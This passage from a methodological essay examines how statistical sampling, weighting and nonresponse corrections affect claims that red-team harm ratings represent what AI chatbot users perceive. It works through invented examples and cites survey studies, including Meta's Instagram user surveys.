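The rater variance measures how much people differ in overall strictness, and the item variance measures how much outputs differ in the number of people who call them harmful. The residual variance covers everything else, such as one person's particular dislike of one joke. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of the total.

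Suppose that 300 raters each judge 20 of 40 outputs, which makes 6,000 ratings, and that they call half of what they see harmful. Let the rater variance be 0.04, the item variance 0.06 and the residual variance 0.15. Then

variance of the average = 0.04 ÷ 300 + 0.06 ÷ 40 + 0.15 ÷ 6,000 = 0.00013 + 0.00150 + 0.00003 = 0.00166

and the margin is about ±8 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 6,000 ratings as independent would divide the whole variance, 0.25, by 6,000 and get ±1.3 points. The smaller figure is wrong because the ratings come from only 300 people and, above all, concern only 40 outputs. The choice of outputs accounts for 90 per cent of the variance.

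The next table changes the numbers of raters, items and ratings and keeps the three variances the same.

| Raters | Items | Ratings | Ratings per item | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 | 6,000 | 150 | ±8.0 points |
| 600 | 40 | 12,000 | 300 | ±7.8 points |
| 300 | 80 | 6,000 | 75 | ±5.9 points |
| 300 | 300 | 6,000 | 20 | ±3.7 points |
| 300 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 1 | ±2.5 points |

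Doubling the number of outputs cuts the margin of error by a quarter without requiring more ratings, while doubling the number of people and ratings barely reduces it. An organiser can also bring the margin down to ±2.5 points by dropping the item term, but the claim then covers only the 40 outputs in hand.

Repeated ratings from the same person also matter in real data. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated two models, one of which matched the human answers less well, and tested whether they could distinguish the two using samples of the ratings. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045 when they kept track of the raters. A lower p-value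 means that chance alone would produce such a difference less often. In a larger dataset, where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, four of the eight measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to show a clear difference.

A study that only ranks models can use fewer items than one that reports a harm rate, because provocative prompts, like strict raters, tend to raise every model's rate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, therefore gives a formula for ranking that omits the separate rater and item terms. It keeps only the variation that affects some models more than others, such as a rater's dislike of one model's style. An organiser who used that formula to report how many users see harm would get a margin of error that was much too small.

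### More items or more ratings of each

Recent research on how to divide a fixed number of ratings among items seems to contradict the table. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. With the total number of responses fixed, they got more repeatable results by collecting as many as 100 per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran simulations based on five sets of human ratings. For each set, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but the smallest sufficient total almost always included more than ten raters per item.

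These studies examine whether a test can distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one, and several of their measures compare how people's answers are distributed on each item. Those measures need many raters per item, because one or two answers give almost no information about the distribution. *Forest vs Tree* found that the best way to divide a budget between items and raters per item depends on the measure, and that adding raters per item helps most when the measure uses the full distribution of answers. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites work by Dorner and Hardt in which, under particular assumptions, a large enough budget is better spent on new items.

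A red team should therefore decide what it wants to know before dividing its budget. To estimate the average harm rate over all conversations, it should judge many conversations a few times each. To learn whether a particular reply divides users 50 to 50 or 80 to 20, it needs many raters for that reply. The margin of error for one reply is up to ±22 points with 20 randomly drawn raters and up to ±10 with 100.

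Cost matters too, since someone has to produce each new conversation. STAR's participants spent 1,614 hours attacking and 1,622 hours rating, for 8,360 dialogues. That is about 12 minutes to produce a dialogue and, at two ratings per dialogue, about six minutes for each rating. For an average harm rate, a standard result from sampling theory gives

best number of ratings per item = √[(residual variance ÷ item variance) × (cost of a new item ÷ cost of a rating)]

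With the invented variances and STAR's times, the ideal number of raters per dialogue for estimating an average is √(2.5 × 2), or about 2.2, so STAR's two would be close to ideal.

### Small groups

Organisers often want a figure for each demographic group, but each group is much smaller than the full sample. If STAR's 313 participants were spread evenly over 12 groups, each group would have about 26 people. For 26 people drawn at random, half of whom call an output harmful, the margin of error is ±19 points, so the result is compatible with anything from 31 to 69 per cent of that demographic group seeing harm. The margin for the difference between two such groups is ±27 points.

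Weidinger and colleagues knew about this problem and limited their tests to eight combinations of race and gender. Some of their groups were still small. Based on the percentages they report, about 23 participants were Asian and about six were non-binary.

Asking the same few people to judge more outputs reduces the margin of error only up to a point. With a rater variance of 0.04, differences in strictness between raters alone give a group of 26 a margin of about ±8 points, however many outputs they judge. For a group of six, the margin is at least ±16 points.

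Reporting many groups also raises the chance that at least one result is misleading. If an organiser publishes twelve 95 per cent intervals, and each independently has a one in twenty chance of missing the true value, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. The most striking group in the report may stand out only because of sampling error, as an odd subgroup in an election poll can.

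### What a margin of error means for a quota sample

All these margins assume random selection. For a quota sample, a margin measures only how much the figure would vary if the organiser recruited people and collected attacks again in the same way.

The organiser can estimate the margin of error by resampling. A program picks people at random from the existing team, allowing repeats, until it has filled the same quotas. It then recalculates the harm rate, and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. The program must redraw the outputs as well as the people, or the margin in the worked example would come out at about ±2.5 points instead of ±8. A few attackers often write most of the attacks, and 40 outputs from two attackers who repeat themselves contain much less information than 40 from different people, so the program should also redraw each attacker's outputs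 together.

The resulting margin leaves out selection bias, as it did in the British polls of 2015. In the worked example, the organiser could report that 50 per cent of ratings were "harmful", with a margin of ±8 points for how much the result would vary if someone repeated the exercise in the same way. But if users who see harm were half as likely to join the team as those who don't, a team result of 50 per cent would correspond to 67 per cent of users. If they were twice as likely, it would correspond to 33 per cent. The range from 33 to 67 per cent is about twice as wide as the reported interval, before adding any sampling error.

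The interval of 42 to 58 per cent also applies only to further attacks of the same kind. Users might call 2 per cent or 10 per cent of their ordinary conversations harmful, and the red team's margin of error doesn't show which figure is closer.

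## Weighting and statistical modelling after recruitment

Once the ratings are in, an organiser can still weight them, counting some people's answers more than others'. Pollsters do this to nearly every survey they publish. A red team may need weighting because some quotas went unfilled, as happened in STAR, or because the quotas came from a census and the claim is about users. Weighting can repair premise 1 if the organiser knows who the users are, but it can repair premise 2, that participants judge as others in their cell would, only in some circumstances.

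### Post-stratification, raking and multilevel regression

In an invented example, 100 testers judge one output. The team has too many women and young people, and only four older men.

| Group | Share of users | Testers | Say "harmful" | Weight from post-stratification | Weight from raking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 35 | 30% | 40 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Women 35 and over | 20% | 20 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.43 |
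| Men under 35 | 30% | 36 | 25% | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Men 35 and over | 20% | 4 | 75% | 5.00 | 2.86 |

Without any weighting, 38 per cent of the team say "harmful".

Post-stratification gives each person a weight equal to their group's share of users divided by its share of the team. Women under 35 are 30 per cent of users and 40 per cent of testers, so each counts as 0.75 of a person. Each of the four older men counts as five people. The weighted result is

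0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 44.5%

If one of the older men changed his mind, this figure would move by five percentage points. Unequal weights always cost some precision, and the usual formula for the loss is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights = 100² ÷ 167.5 = 60

The 100 weighted testers therefore give about as precise a figure as 60 who all count equally, before any allowance for selection bias.

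An organiser who knows only the separate totals, here that half of users are women and 60 per cent are under 35, can use raking. A program first corrects the balance of the sexes by counting each woman as 0.83 and each man as 1.25. People under 35 then make up 78 per cent of the weighted team, so the program multiplies their weights by 0.77 and everyone else's by 1.85. That raises women's share to 56 per cent, so the program alternates between the two corrections until both totals are right. The result is 41.1 per cent. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* calls raking the most basic of the methods it tested, and Pew uses it for its own surveys. As with separate quotas, the combinations can still be wrong. After raking, older men count for 11 per cent of the team, although they are 20 per cent of users.

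Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, deals with the problem of tiny groups. A statistical model first estimates the rate in each group, using the answers of similar groups as well as the group's own. The organiser then multiplies each estimate by the group's share of users, as in ordinary post-stratification. In the table, young men are 15 points less likely than young women to say "harmful", and older women are 10 points more likely than young women. If the same differences held for older men, their rate would be 35 per cent, but their own four answers put it at 75. The model compromises between the two figures, and leans more towards a group's own answers the more of them there are. Suppose it settles halfway, at 55 per cent, and leaves the other groups alone. Then

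0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 55 = 40.5%

and one older man's change of mind moves the total by 2.5 points instead of five.

MRP needs more information about the population than raking does. The organiser must know what share of the population has each combination of characteristics, not just the total for each characteristic (*Bounding MrP*, 2026). MRP also needs a reasonably large sample. In *Know your population and know your model*, Kennedy and Gelman (2019) recommend it to psychologists who work with volunteers, but doubt that it would help much with a sample of about 50.

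The same 100 answers have produced estimates of 38, 44.5, 41.1 and 40.5 per cent. If the other groups' rates are accurate, the best estimate depends on the true rate for older men. If that rate is 35 per cent, the true total is 36.5 per cent and the unweighted figure of 38 is the closest. If it is 75 per cent, the post-stratified figure of 44.5 is exactly right. The table doesn't show which rate is correct. Every estimate also relies on a form of premise 2, which Kennedy and Gelman call an assumption of equivalence.

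### What demographic weighting leaves behind

In the earlier example where people who see harm are half as likely to join, 17.6 per cent of recruits in every cell see harm, instead of 30 per cent, so weighting the cells still gives 17.6 per cent. MRP gives the same result, because a model fitted to these answers will estimate that figure for every cell.

Pew Research Center tested how much weighting reduces error in real quota samples. In the summer of 2016 it bought more than 30,000 online interviews from three companies, which all filled the same demographic quotas. It weighted them by raking and by two more complex methods, alone and in combination, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting. No procedure brought it below 6 points, or about 70 per cent of the original error.

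The choice of characteristics mattered much more than the choice of method. Complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points on average. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the demographic characteristics cut the average error by a further 1.4 points. The gain was largest for questions about political engagement, where the unweighted samples were off by 22.3 points. Weighting by demographics alone reduced that error by 2.9 points, and weighting by both demographics and politics reduced it by 11.7. The study did not test MRP, but *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about it, citing earlier research in which the choice of variables mattered more than the model.

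A red team that has already filled quotas for age, sex and ethnicity has even less to gain from weighting by them again, and doing so may make its results less accurate. Pew Research Center cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often reduced bias only slightly and sometimes increased it. Bias can increase when the few people who get large weights are unusual for their group. Slides by the polling company Langer Research (2026) list eight studies to support the statement that adjustments to opt-in surveys "do not consistently improve accuracy".

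### Weighting by experience of online abuse

Weighting works when the organiser has measured the characteristic that made the team unusual. Suppose that half of a service's users have met a lot of abuse online, and that 45 per cent of them would judge a certain output harmful. Of the other half, 15 per cent would. The true share is

0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 15 = 30%

People who have met a lot of abuse are tired of it and seldom volunteer, so they make up only 20 per cent of the team. The team reports

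0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 15 = 21%

If the organiser asked testers about their experience, each tester who has met a lot of abuse can be counted as 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 people, and each of the others as 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Each group then makes up half of the weighted sample, as it should, and the result is again 30 per cent. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, since 300 testers with these weights give about the same precision as 192 with equal weights.

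The example is plausible because Li and colleagues found a link between online toxicity and harm ratings, but the correction depends on two conditions.

The organiser must know what share of users have experienced a lot of abuse. If the true share is 50 per cent and the organiser puts it at 35, the weighted result will be 25.5 per cent. No census measures this share, and a pop-up survey of users would reach only those who chose to answer. Pew Research Center had a similar problem with party and religion, which no US government survey measures, and took its figures from other high-quality surveys. An organiser could do the same with a good random survey that included a question about online abuse, provided that it covered the service's users and that the testers answered the same question. People may interpret "a lot of abuse" differently in a survey about crime than in a questionnaire they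 fill in just before sending abusive messages to a chatbot.

The second condition is that testers must judge harm as other users with the same level of experience of abuse would. This is premise 2 with experience of abuse in place of age or sex.

### Copying ratings to match a population

AI developers also use people's ratings to train programs that flag harmful text, and an unbalanced group of raters can distort what these programs learn. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies ratings from under-represented groups until each group's share of the ratings matches its share of the population.

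The researchers tested weighting on 3,000 tweets that many people had already rated. From those ratings they simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of person, one less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the other more likely. The difference from the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. For each tweet, a balanced set had six ratings from each type, while an unbalanced set had six from the milder type and three from the stricter. To correct the imbalance, the researchers weighted the milder ratings by 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 and the stricter ones by 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5, so each strict rating counted twice as much as a mild one. They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, on each set.

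For offensive language, a model trained on the ratings corrected by copying predicted the share of people who would object to a tweet about as well as one trained on the balanced set. Models trained on unbalanced ratings did worse, and increasingly so as the two types diverged. The models hardly differed in how well they sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which raters reported much less often, copying brought no clear improvement across all the tweets, though it showed signs of improvement among tweets that divided raters roughly in half.

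These results show what copying can do under favourable conditions. In the simulation, a person's type was the only reason for the imbalance, and the researchers knew each rater's type and that the population was split evenly between the two types. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it is hard to know which characteristics affect ratings and to find good population figures for them. Raters also sometimes give false information about themselves. An analyst who counted the copies as new ratings would also report too small a margin of error, because copying three strict ratings doesn't add the views of three more strict people.

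### Weighting to AI users instead of all adults

Even with well-measured characteristics, an organiser can weight to the wrong population. In June 2026, Jennifer Zou of the company Profound surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, recruited through Prolific. Such surveys are often weighted to the census, but Zou (2026) argues in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* that doing so would "inject bias rather than remove it". The sample contained only AI users, and census weights would have pulled it towards the age and education of people who don't use AI.

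No census of AI users exists, so Zou built one from two sources. For each combination of age and education, the calculation is

group's share of AI users = adults in the group × share of them who use AI ÷ all adult AI users

The numbers of adults came from the Census Bureau. Pew had published rates of AI use by age and by education, but not for combinations of the two, so Zou used raking to estimate a rate for each combination that agreed with both sets of figures.

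In the earlier invented example, 30 per cent of adults are younger. If 70 per cent of younger adults and 20 per cent of older adults use a service, younger adults make up 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.14) = 60 per cent of its users. Weighting to those users instead of the census then lowers the result from 34 to 28 per cent.

A red team could copy this method cheaply, and it is the best available repair for premise 1 when a company won't share its user records. It suits claims about AI users in general better than claims about one product. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Claude were 33 on average, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The method also doesn't correct for differences between Prolific's members and other users of the same age and education. Zou calls the sample representative and puts its effective size at about 1,800, or 1,300 when the weights also cover industry, but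 those figures account only for unequal weights.

### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, the fullest attempt so far to apply these methods to judgements of AI. The researchers recruited 23,404 participants, all from Prolific, in 22 strata defined by age, ethnicity and politics in the United States and Britain. The participants compared 28 chatbot models that are now out of date. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions, one of which was about trust, ethics and safety.

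A hierarchical model, which shares information between groups much as MRP does, turned the choices into scores. It predicts how a given person will choose between two chatbots from

advantage = difference in general quality + (difference for the person's age group + difference for their ethnic group + difference for their politics) ÷ √3

The researchers then averaged the group differences using population shares in place of the groups' shares of the sample.

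Preferences differed most by age. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. A developer who tested only with young people would have picked a chatbot that older people liked much less.

On trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10 per cent for the overall winner. The paper suggests that the models may have been about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge safety. If the second explanation is right, perceived harm would be hard to measure. Attacks produce many replies worth judging, but users rarely see such replies, and ordinary conversations may contain so little harm that even thousands of raters mostly see none.

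HUMAINE comes closer than most red teams to meeting several of the premises. Participants chose their own subjects (premise 4), judged conversations they had taken part in (premise 5), and were numerous enough to compare broad groups (premise 6). But they were paid to have the conversations. They also said which of two models was better, not whether either had done harm, so weighting their answers cannot show what share of users perceive harm.

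Premise 1 holds only if the target population is the general public of two countries. The weights come from the census rather than from data on chatbot users, and they leave out gender and education. The researchers also describe the political weights as census data, but the US census doesn't record party affiliation.

Premises 2 and 3 are assumptions. The scores treat Prolific's members as typical of everyone of the same age, ethnicity and politics, and the reported 95.6 per cent probability that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model depends on this assumption. People could take part more than once, but the formula has no term for individual tastes, so the stated certainty is probably too high even for Prolific's own members.

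All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies the participants and stands to gain if developers decide they need demographic samples. The data are public, so others can redo the calculations.

### Filling gaps with simulated respondents

An organiser can use a language model to estimate how the people missing from an empty quota cell would have answered, but in one study the models were weakest for the kinds of group that a red team is most likely to be missing. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For women, a model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. But in a second dataset, on chatbot safety, errors grew as the groups became narrower, and they were generally larger for ethnic minorities. People also did better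 than most models at predicting where men and non-binary people would differ.

Asking a model to play individual respondents brings other problems. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated answers with a Pew survey on economic opinions. Models trained to be assistants roughly doubled the real differences between demographic groups, while the same models before that training shrank them to about 70 per cent of their real size. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 people asked about affordable housing near their homes. The best model put the difference between owners and renters at −0.242, close to the real figure of −0.285. But within groups its answers typically varied only about a tenth as much as people's did, and it understated the owner-renter difference among Republicans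 and overstated it among Independents.

These were mostly small models, and better ones may make smaller errors. But even then, researchers would have to check the simulated answers against real ones. Amin and colleagues treated crowdworkers' ratings as the truth, so a model that matched them perfectly would also reproduce any selection bias in those ratings. If nobody has managed to recruit a group, researchers have no real answers from it to use as a check.

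### When the judgement itself affects who joins

In the example about online abuse, people stayed away because of their experience, regardless of how they judged the output. In the 17.6 per cent example, their judgement of the output itself affected whether they took part, which survey researchers call nonignorable nonresponse. The table shows both kinds of selection applied to the same users, half of whom have experienced a lot of abuse, with each team then weighted by experience of abuse.

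| Who is less likely to join | Testers who have met a lot of abuse | Team reports | After weighting | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have met a lot of abuse (a quarter as likely) | 20% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| People who would say "harmful" (half as likely) | 46% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 30% |

The second team looks better matched to the users, because a group that makes up 50 per cent of users makes up 46 per cent of this team, compared with 20 per cent of the first. But weighting removes only one of the second team's 12.4 points of error, because the people who see harm stayed away at each level of experience.

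Elections show how large the remaining error can be. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, applied MRP to the Cooperative Election Study, the survey that Chooi analysed by state. Their model included age, gender, race, education, region and how each state and district voted in the previous election. In both 2020 and 2024 it still understated the Republican share by 16 to 18 points on average across 436 congressional districts. Some of the error arose because the model didn't use the survey's own weights, which Metrick and Wang estimate account for about 62 per cent of the selection. Some arose because MRP pulls unusual districts towards the average. Republicans were also less likely to be in the sample than Democrats with the same characteristics.

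Metrick and Wang could then estimate a correction from the 2020 results and apply it to 2024, as Chooi had done with 2016. Afterwards, 98.2 per cent of the districts' results fell inside their 95 per cent ranges. They stress that such a correction "can only be estimated where the outcome is known", and the earlier formula that links the true share, p, to the relative chance of joining, r, shows why. If q is the share the team reports, the formula becomes

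q ÷ (1 − q) = r × p ÷ (1 − p)

For an election poll, r can be calculated because the poll provides the reported share, q, and the election provides the true share, p. A red team provides only q, so a reported share of 17.6 per cent is consistent with a true share of 30 per cent if r is 0.5, or 46 per cent if r is 0.25. Past red teams can't be used to estimate r unless someone has established the true share for at least one of them.

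Some methods are designed to work without a known result. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, looked for signs of reluctance among people who responded. In the 2024 American National Election Study, respondents rated the interview on a seven-point scale, and those who disliked it were also less satisfied with life. The method assumes that this trend extends to people who refused the interview. With a nonresponse rate of 65 per cent, it raised the estimated share of Americans "not satisfied at all" with life from 2 per cent to 15 per cent. It hardly changed the results on the death penalty, where reluctant and eager respondents gave similar answers.

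An organiser could try something similar by recording which testers hesitated over the content warning, skipped items or disliked the work. If those testers saw much more harm than the rest, that would suggest the team's figure is too low, but it would not be a sound basis for correcting it. Lafférs and colleagues note that their method depends more on its assumptions when few people respond and selection is strong. About a third of the people they invited responded, and they extrapolated to the other two-thirds. A red team would have to extrapolate from 300 testers to perhaps a billion users.

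## Study designs that would support claims about users

Weighting cannot recover the views of people who did not take part for reasons nobody measured, so better evidence about users has to come from how a study selects participants and outputs. The table ranks five designs from strongest to weakest and refers to the six premises by number.

| Design | Premises it helps most | Main cost | Likeliest way to fail |
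|---|---|---|---|
| Random invitations to the system's own users | 1, 3, 4, 5 | The company's cooperation | Refusals, or a company that buries the result |
| Random-sample panel, screened for users | 1 and 3, within one country | Many interviews with non-users | Poor memory, few users of any one product |
| Red team finds failures, random sample of users judges them | 1, 3, and 4 if logs supply frequencies | Two studies and access to logs | Failures that nobody found |
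| Quota red team plus a small random sample | A test of 2 | A few hundred extra interviews | A gap that varies between items |
| Quota red team alone, with a sensitivity analysis | 1 | Little beyond the red team itself | Premise 2 remains an assumption |

None of the designs guarantees premise 2, that participants judge as others in their group would, because people can always refuse to take part. Premise 6 depends on the budget in every case.

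### A random sample of the system's own users

The company draws accounts at random from its records and invites their holders either to rate a few of their own recent conversations, which the company also picks at random, or to say what has happened to them in the past week. The people judging the replies are then the ones who received them.

The company should sample accounts rather than visits, because a pop-up that appears in one visit out of a hundred will reach someone who visits 20 times a week ten times as often as someone who visits twice. The list of accounts to sample from should include people who recently stopped using the service, because a harmful reply may be why they left.

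The closest precedent is Meta's survey of a random sample of Instagram users in the summer of 2021, described in slides that later became a court exhibit (Meta, 2024). The survey covered 22 kinds of bad experience, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to crashes and too many ads. Meta asked each person about five of them, chosen at random, and 51.6 per cent had experienced at least one of their five in the past seven days. The figure was 57.3 per cent among users aged 16 and 17 and 31.2 per cent among those aged 45 or over.

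The 51.6 per cent figure includes crashes and ads, so it is not a rate of harm. But the survey also asked people which emotions they had felt and for how long, and an AI company could use such questions to separate harm from annoyance.

Meta also surveyed a "holdout" group of users, who did not have that half-year's changes to the app. Users with the changes were less likely to report violent or disturbing images that had bothered them, and more likely to report worries about their data. Meta wanted a sample large enough to detect differences of one percentage point. If 10 per cent of users have a problem, an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference requires about 14,000 answers to each question per group. Because each person was asked only five of the 22 questions, that means about 62,000 people per group.

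The figures for teenagers show how easily a good survey can be misreported. Arturo Bejar, then a consultant at Instagram, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that 21.8 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had been the target of bullying in the past week and 24.4 per cent had received unwanted advances. Bejar explains in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (2023) that these percentages excluded everyone who had reported no bad experience. Since 54.1 per cent of the age group had reported one, the shares of all users aged 13 to 15 were roughly 12 and 13 per cent. Age was also the last question, and only 67.5 per cent of respondents reached it. An AI company should ask for age early or take it from its records.

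A company that owns survey data can also withhold it. According to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026), Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that Meta does not generally share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against Meta's practices, quotes a Meta researcher who wrote about an instruction to delete survey data "for policy/legal reasons". Mosseri said the researcher was mistaken. MLex (2026) reports that US states suing Meta showed a jury a chat in which employees complained that lawyers had redacted teen-safety information. Although this evidence comes from one side of a lawsuit, it is a good reason to agree before the survey begins that an outside body has the right to publish the results.

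Mosseri has a point about self-reports, since people misremember dates and misread questions. Meta's surveys included the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" partly to stop people from counting older events as recent. But outsiders can't report a user's perception more accurately than the user can. Bejar (2023) told the US Senate that the content looked benign to the company's staff in half of the bad experiences that teenagers on Facebook had flagged as most intense.

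### A panel screened for users

A public body without access to a company's accounts can survey a panel whose members were selected at random, and analyse only the answers of those who use the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, is a good model. Of the 5,650 members of a British research panel invited in late 2024, 3,513 (62 per cent) took part. That rate leaves out people who had refused to join the panel. Most answered online, but 222 answered by telephone because they didn't use the internet or preferred to talk.

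About 40 per cent of the public had used a large language model for at least one of the tasks in the survey. At these rates, an organiser has to invite about 4,000 people to recruit 1,000 such users. Only 7 per cent had used a mental health chatbot, so recruiting 1,000 of those users would take about 23,000 invitations. A panel is therefore much better suited to claims about chatbot users in general than about users of one small product.

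In the same survey, two-thirds of people said they had experienced AI-generated harm a few times, most often false information, fraud or deepfakes. People can't always tell whether AI produced a scam or a picture, so some of these answers are guesses. Asking about a chatbot's replies avoids that problem, though people may still forget a reply or never realise it was false.

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California uses a panel to follow people over time. Its *Social Media Index* (2023) asks 1,965 participants whether they have personally experienced something that affected them negatively, and separately whether they have seen content they consider bad for the world. A survey of chatbot users should ask about these separately too, since the raters of AI-generated images in DIVE gave different scores for harm to themselves and harm to others.

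Panels can produce results quickly. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* drew on interviews with 3,727 British adults over six days in 2025, from a panel recruited by letters to random addresses. But a short survey misses people who are slow to answer. Verian (2026), a research company, says the demographic and political mix of its short, web-only AI poll was "only modestly degraded" compared with what two to three weeks of web and telephone interviews could achieve. This is the company's own assessment, and it doesn't cover differences in how people judge harm.

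### Users judge what the red team finds

Harmful replies may be so rare that a random sample of conversations hardly contains any. If one conversation in 200 is harmful, a sample of 2,000 will include about ten. It is cheaper to let a red team find failures, sort them into types and show examples to a random sample of users. The company then searches its logs to count how often each type occurs. For each type,

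harmful outputs per 1,000 conversations = occurrences per 1,000 conversations × share of users who judge them harmful

and the total is the sum over all types. The figures below are invented.

| Type of failure | Found by red team | Occurrences per 1,000 conversations | Users who say "harmful" | Harmful outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False medical advice | 10 | 3.0 | 40% | 1.20 |
| Insults | 50 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
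| Total | 60 | 3.2 | | 1.36 |

The share of users' judgements that are "harmful" would be 73 per cent if averaged over the red team's finds, but 42.5 per cent if averaged over what happens in real use, because false advice is much more common than insults in real use.

The total is a minimum because it leaves out every type of failure the red team missed. The red team's examples may also be more blatant than everyday ones, so the organiser should take examples from the logs where privacy rules allow. The users who judge these examples are still reading someone else's conversation, so premise 5 is weaker than when people judge their own conversations.

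Social media companies already publish counts of this kind. According to Bond (2021), Meta reported that Instagram users saw hate speech twice in every 10,000 views. Even a rate this low per view can produce a high rate per person. Someone who views 1,000 posts a week would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing hate speech at least once (1 − 0.9998^1000), if views were independent. In the 2021 survey, the share of users who said they had seen discrimination in the past week differed by 19.5 points between the highest and lowest age groups, so it was at least 19.5 per cent in the highest.

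The two figures also measure different things, because Meta counts posts that break its rules while users count whatever they consider discrimination. Bejar told Zuckerberg that nobody knew how much of what people experienced as harassment or racism broke the rules. An AI company has to define its output types by what users object to, or it will count the wrong outputs in its logs.

Outsiders also need a reason to trust counts from private logs. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covers the procedures behind the company's published enforcement figures. An AI company could describe its procedures similarly and let an auditor check them.

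### A small random sample alongside the red team

An organiser who has already recruited a quota red team can put the same questions to a random sample of users. Suppose 40 per cent of 300 testers call a reply harmful, compared with 30 per cent of 400 randomly selected users. The gap is 10 points, with a margin of error of about ±7. With only 100 users, the margin would be about ±11, too wide to establish a gap.

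If the random sample is unbiased, the testers add little to the estimate for that reply, because the best way of combining the two would give the testers about 5 per cent of the weight. The testers are more useful for the hundreds of other items that only they have judged. The organiser can subtract the gap from their results on those items if the gap is about the same for all items. But if testers are 20 points harsher than users about insults and no harsher about medical advice, a correction of 10 points will be wrong for both. The organiser should therefore select the shared items at random from every type and report the gap for each type.

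A small gap between the red team's results and the survey's is also weaker evidence than it looks. If people who see harm avoid both, the results will be similar, but both will understate how much harm users perceive.

### A quota red team by itself

An organiser without a random sample can still choose better quota variables than age and sex, such as how often people use the system and their experience of online abuse, if reliable population figures exist. The organiser can also ask testers questions from a good random survey and compare their answers with the published ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute planned to release its data, which would let an organiser restrict the comparison to people who have used language models. It is a warning sign if testers are much more worried about AI than those people, although similar levels of worry don't prove that the two groups judge harm in the same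 way.

The organiser should then publish how the result would change if people who see harm were more or less likely than others to join the team. The table shows what the earlier formula gives for a team in which 38 per cent say "harmful".

| How likely people who see harm are to join, compared with others | Share of users who see harm |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 55% |
| 0.68 times as likely | 47% |
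| Equally likely | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 29% |
| Twice as likely | 23% |

The second row uses the ratio from the Sentience Institute's comparison of two panels. That comparison concerned a ban on sentient AI, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A majority of users would see harm only if those who do were less than about 0.61 times as likely to join as everyone else. A reader who finds that implausible can accept that most users see no harm, even if the exact share is unknown.

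Quota samples are more reliable in experiments. If the organiser randomly shows half the testers a blunt refusal and half a polite one, how the testers joined doesn't explain the difference between the halves. Ripberger notes that such results often carry over to other kinds of sample, though they may not if the people who joined react to politeness differently from those who didn't.

### When most invited users don't answer

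Refusals affect random samples too, as defenders of quotas point out. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, the three random-sample panels had less than half the average error of the opt-in samples, but all three overstated turnout in the 2020 US election by eight or nine points.

Suppose a company invites users at random, 25 per cent respond, and 30 per cent of those call an output harmful. Depending on whether none or all of the others would agree, the limits for everyone invited are

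lowest possible share = 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 0 = 7.5%

highest possible share = 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 100 = 82.5%

before any allowance for sampling error. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, argue that pollsters should report a margin that covers this uncertainty as well:

total margin of error = ½ × √(response rate² ÷ number of respondents + (1 − response rate)²)

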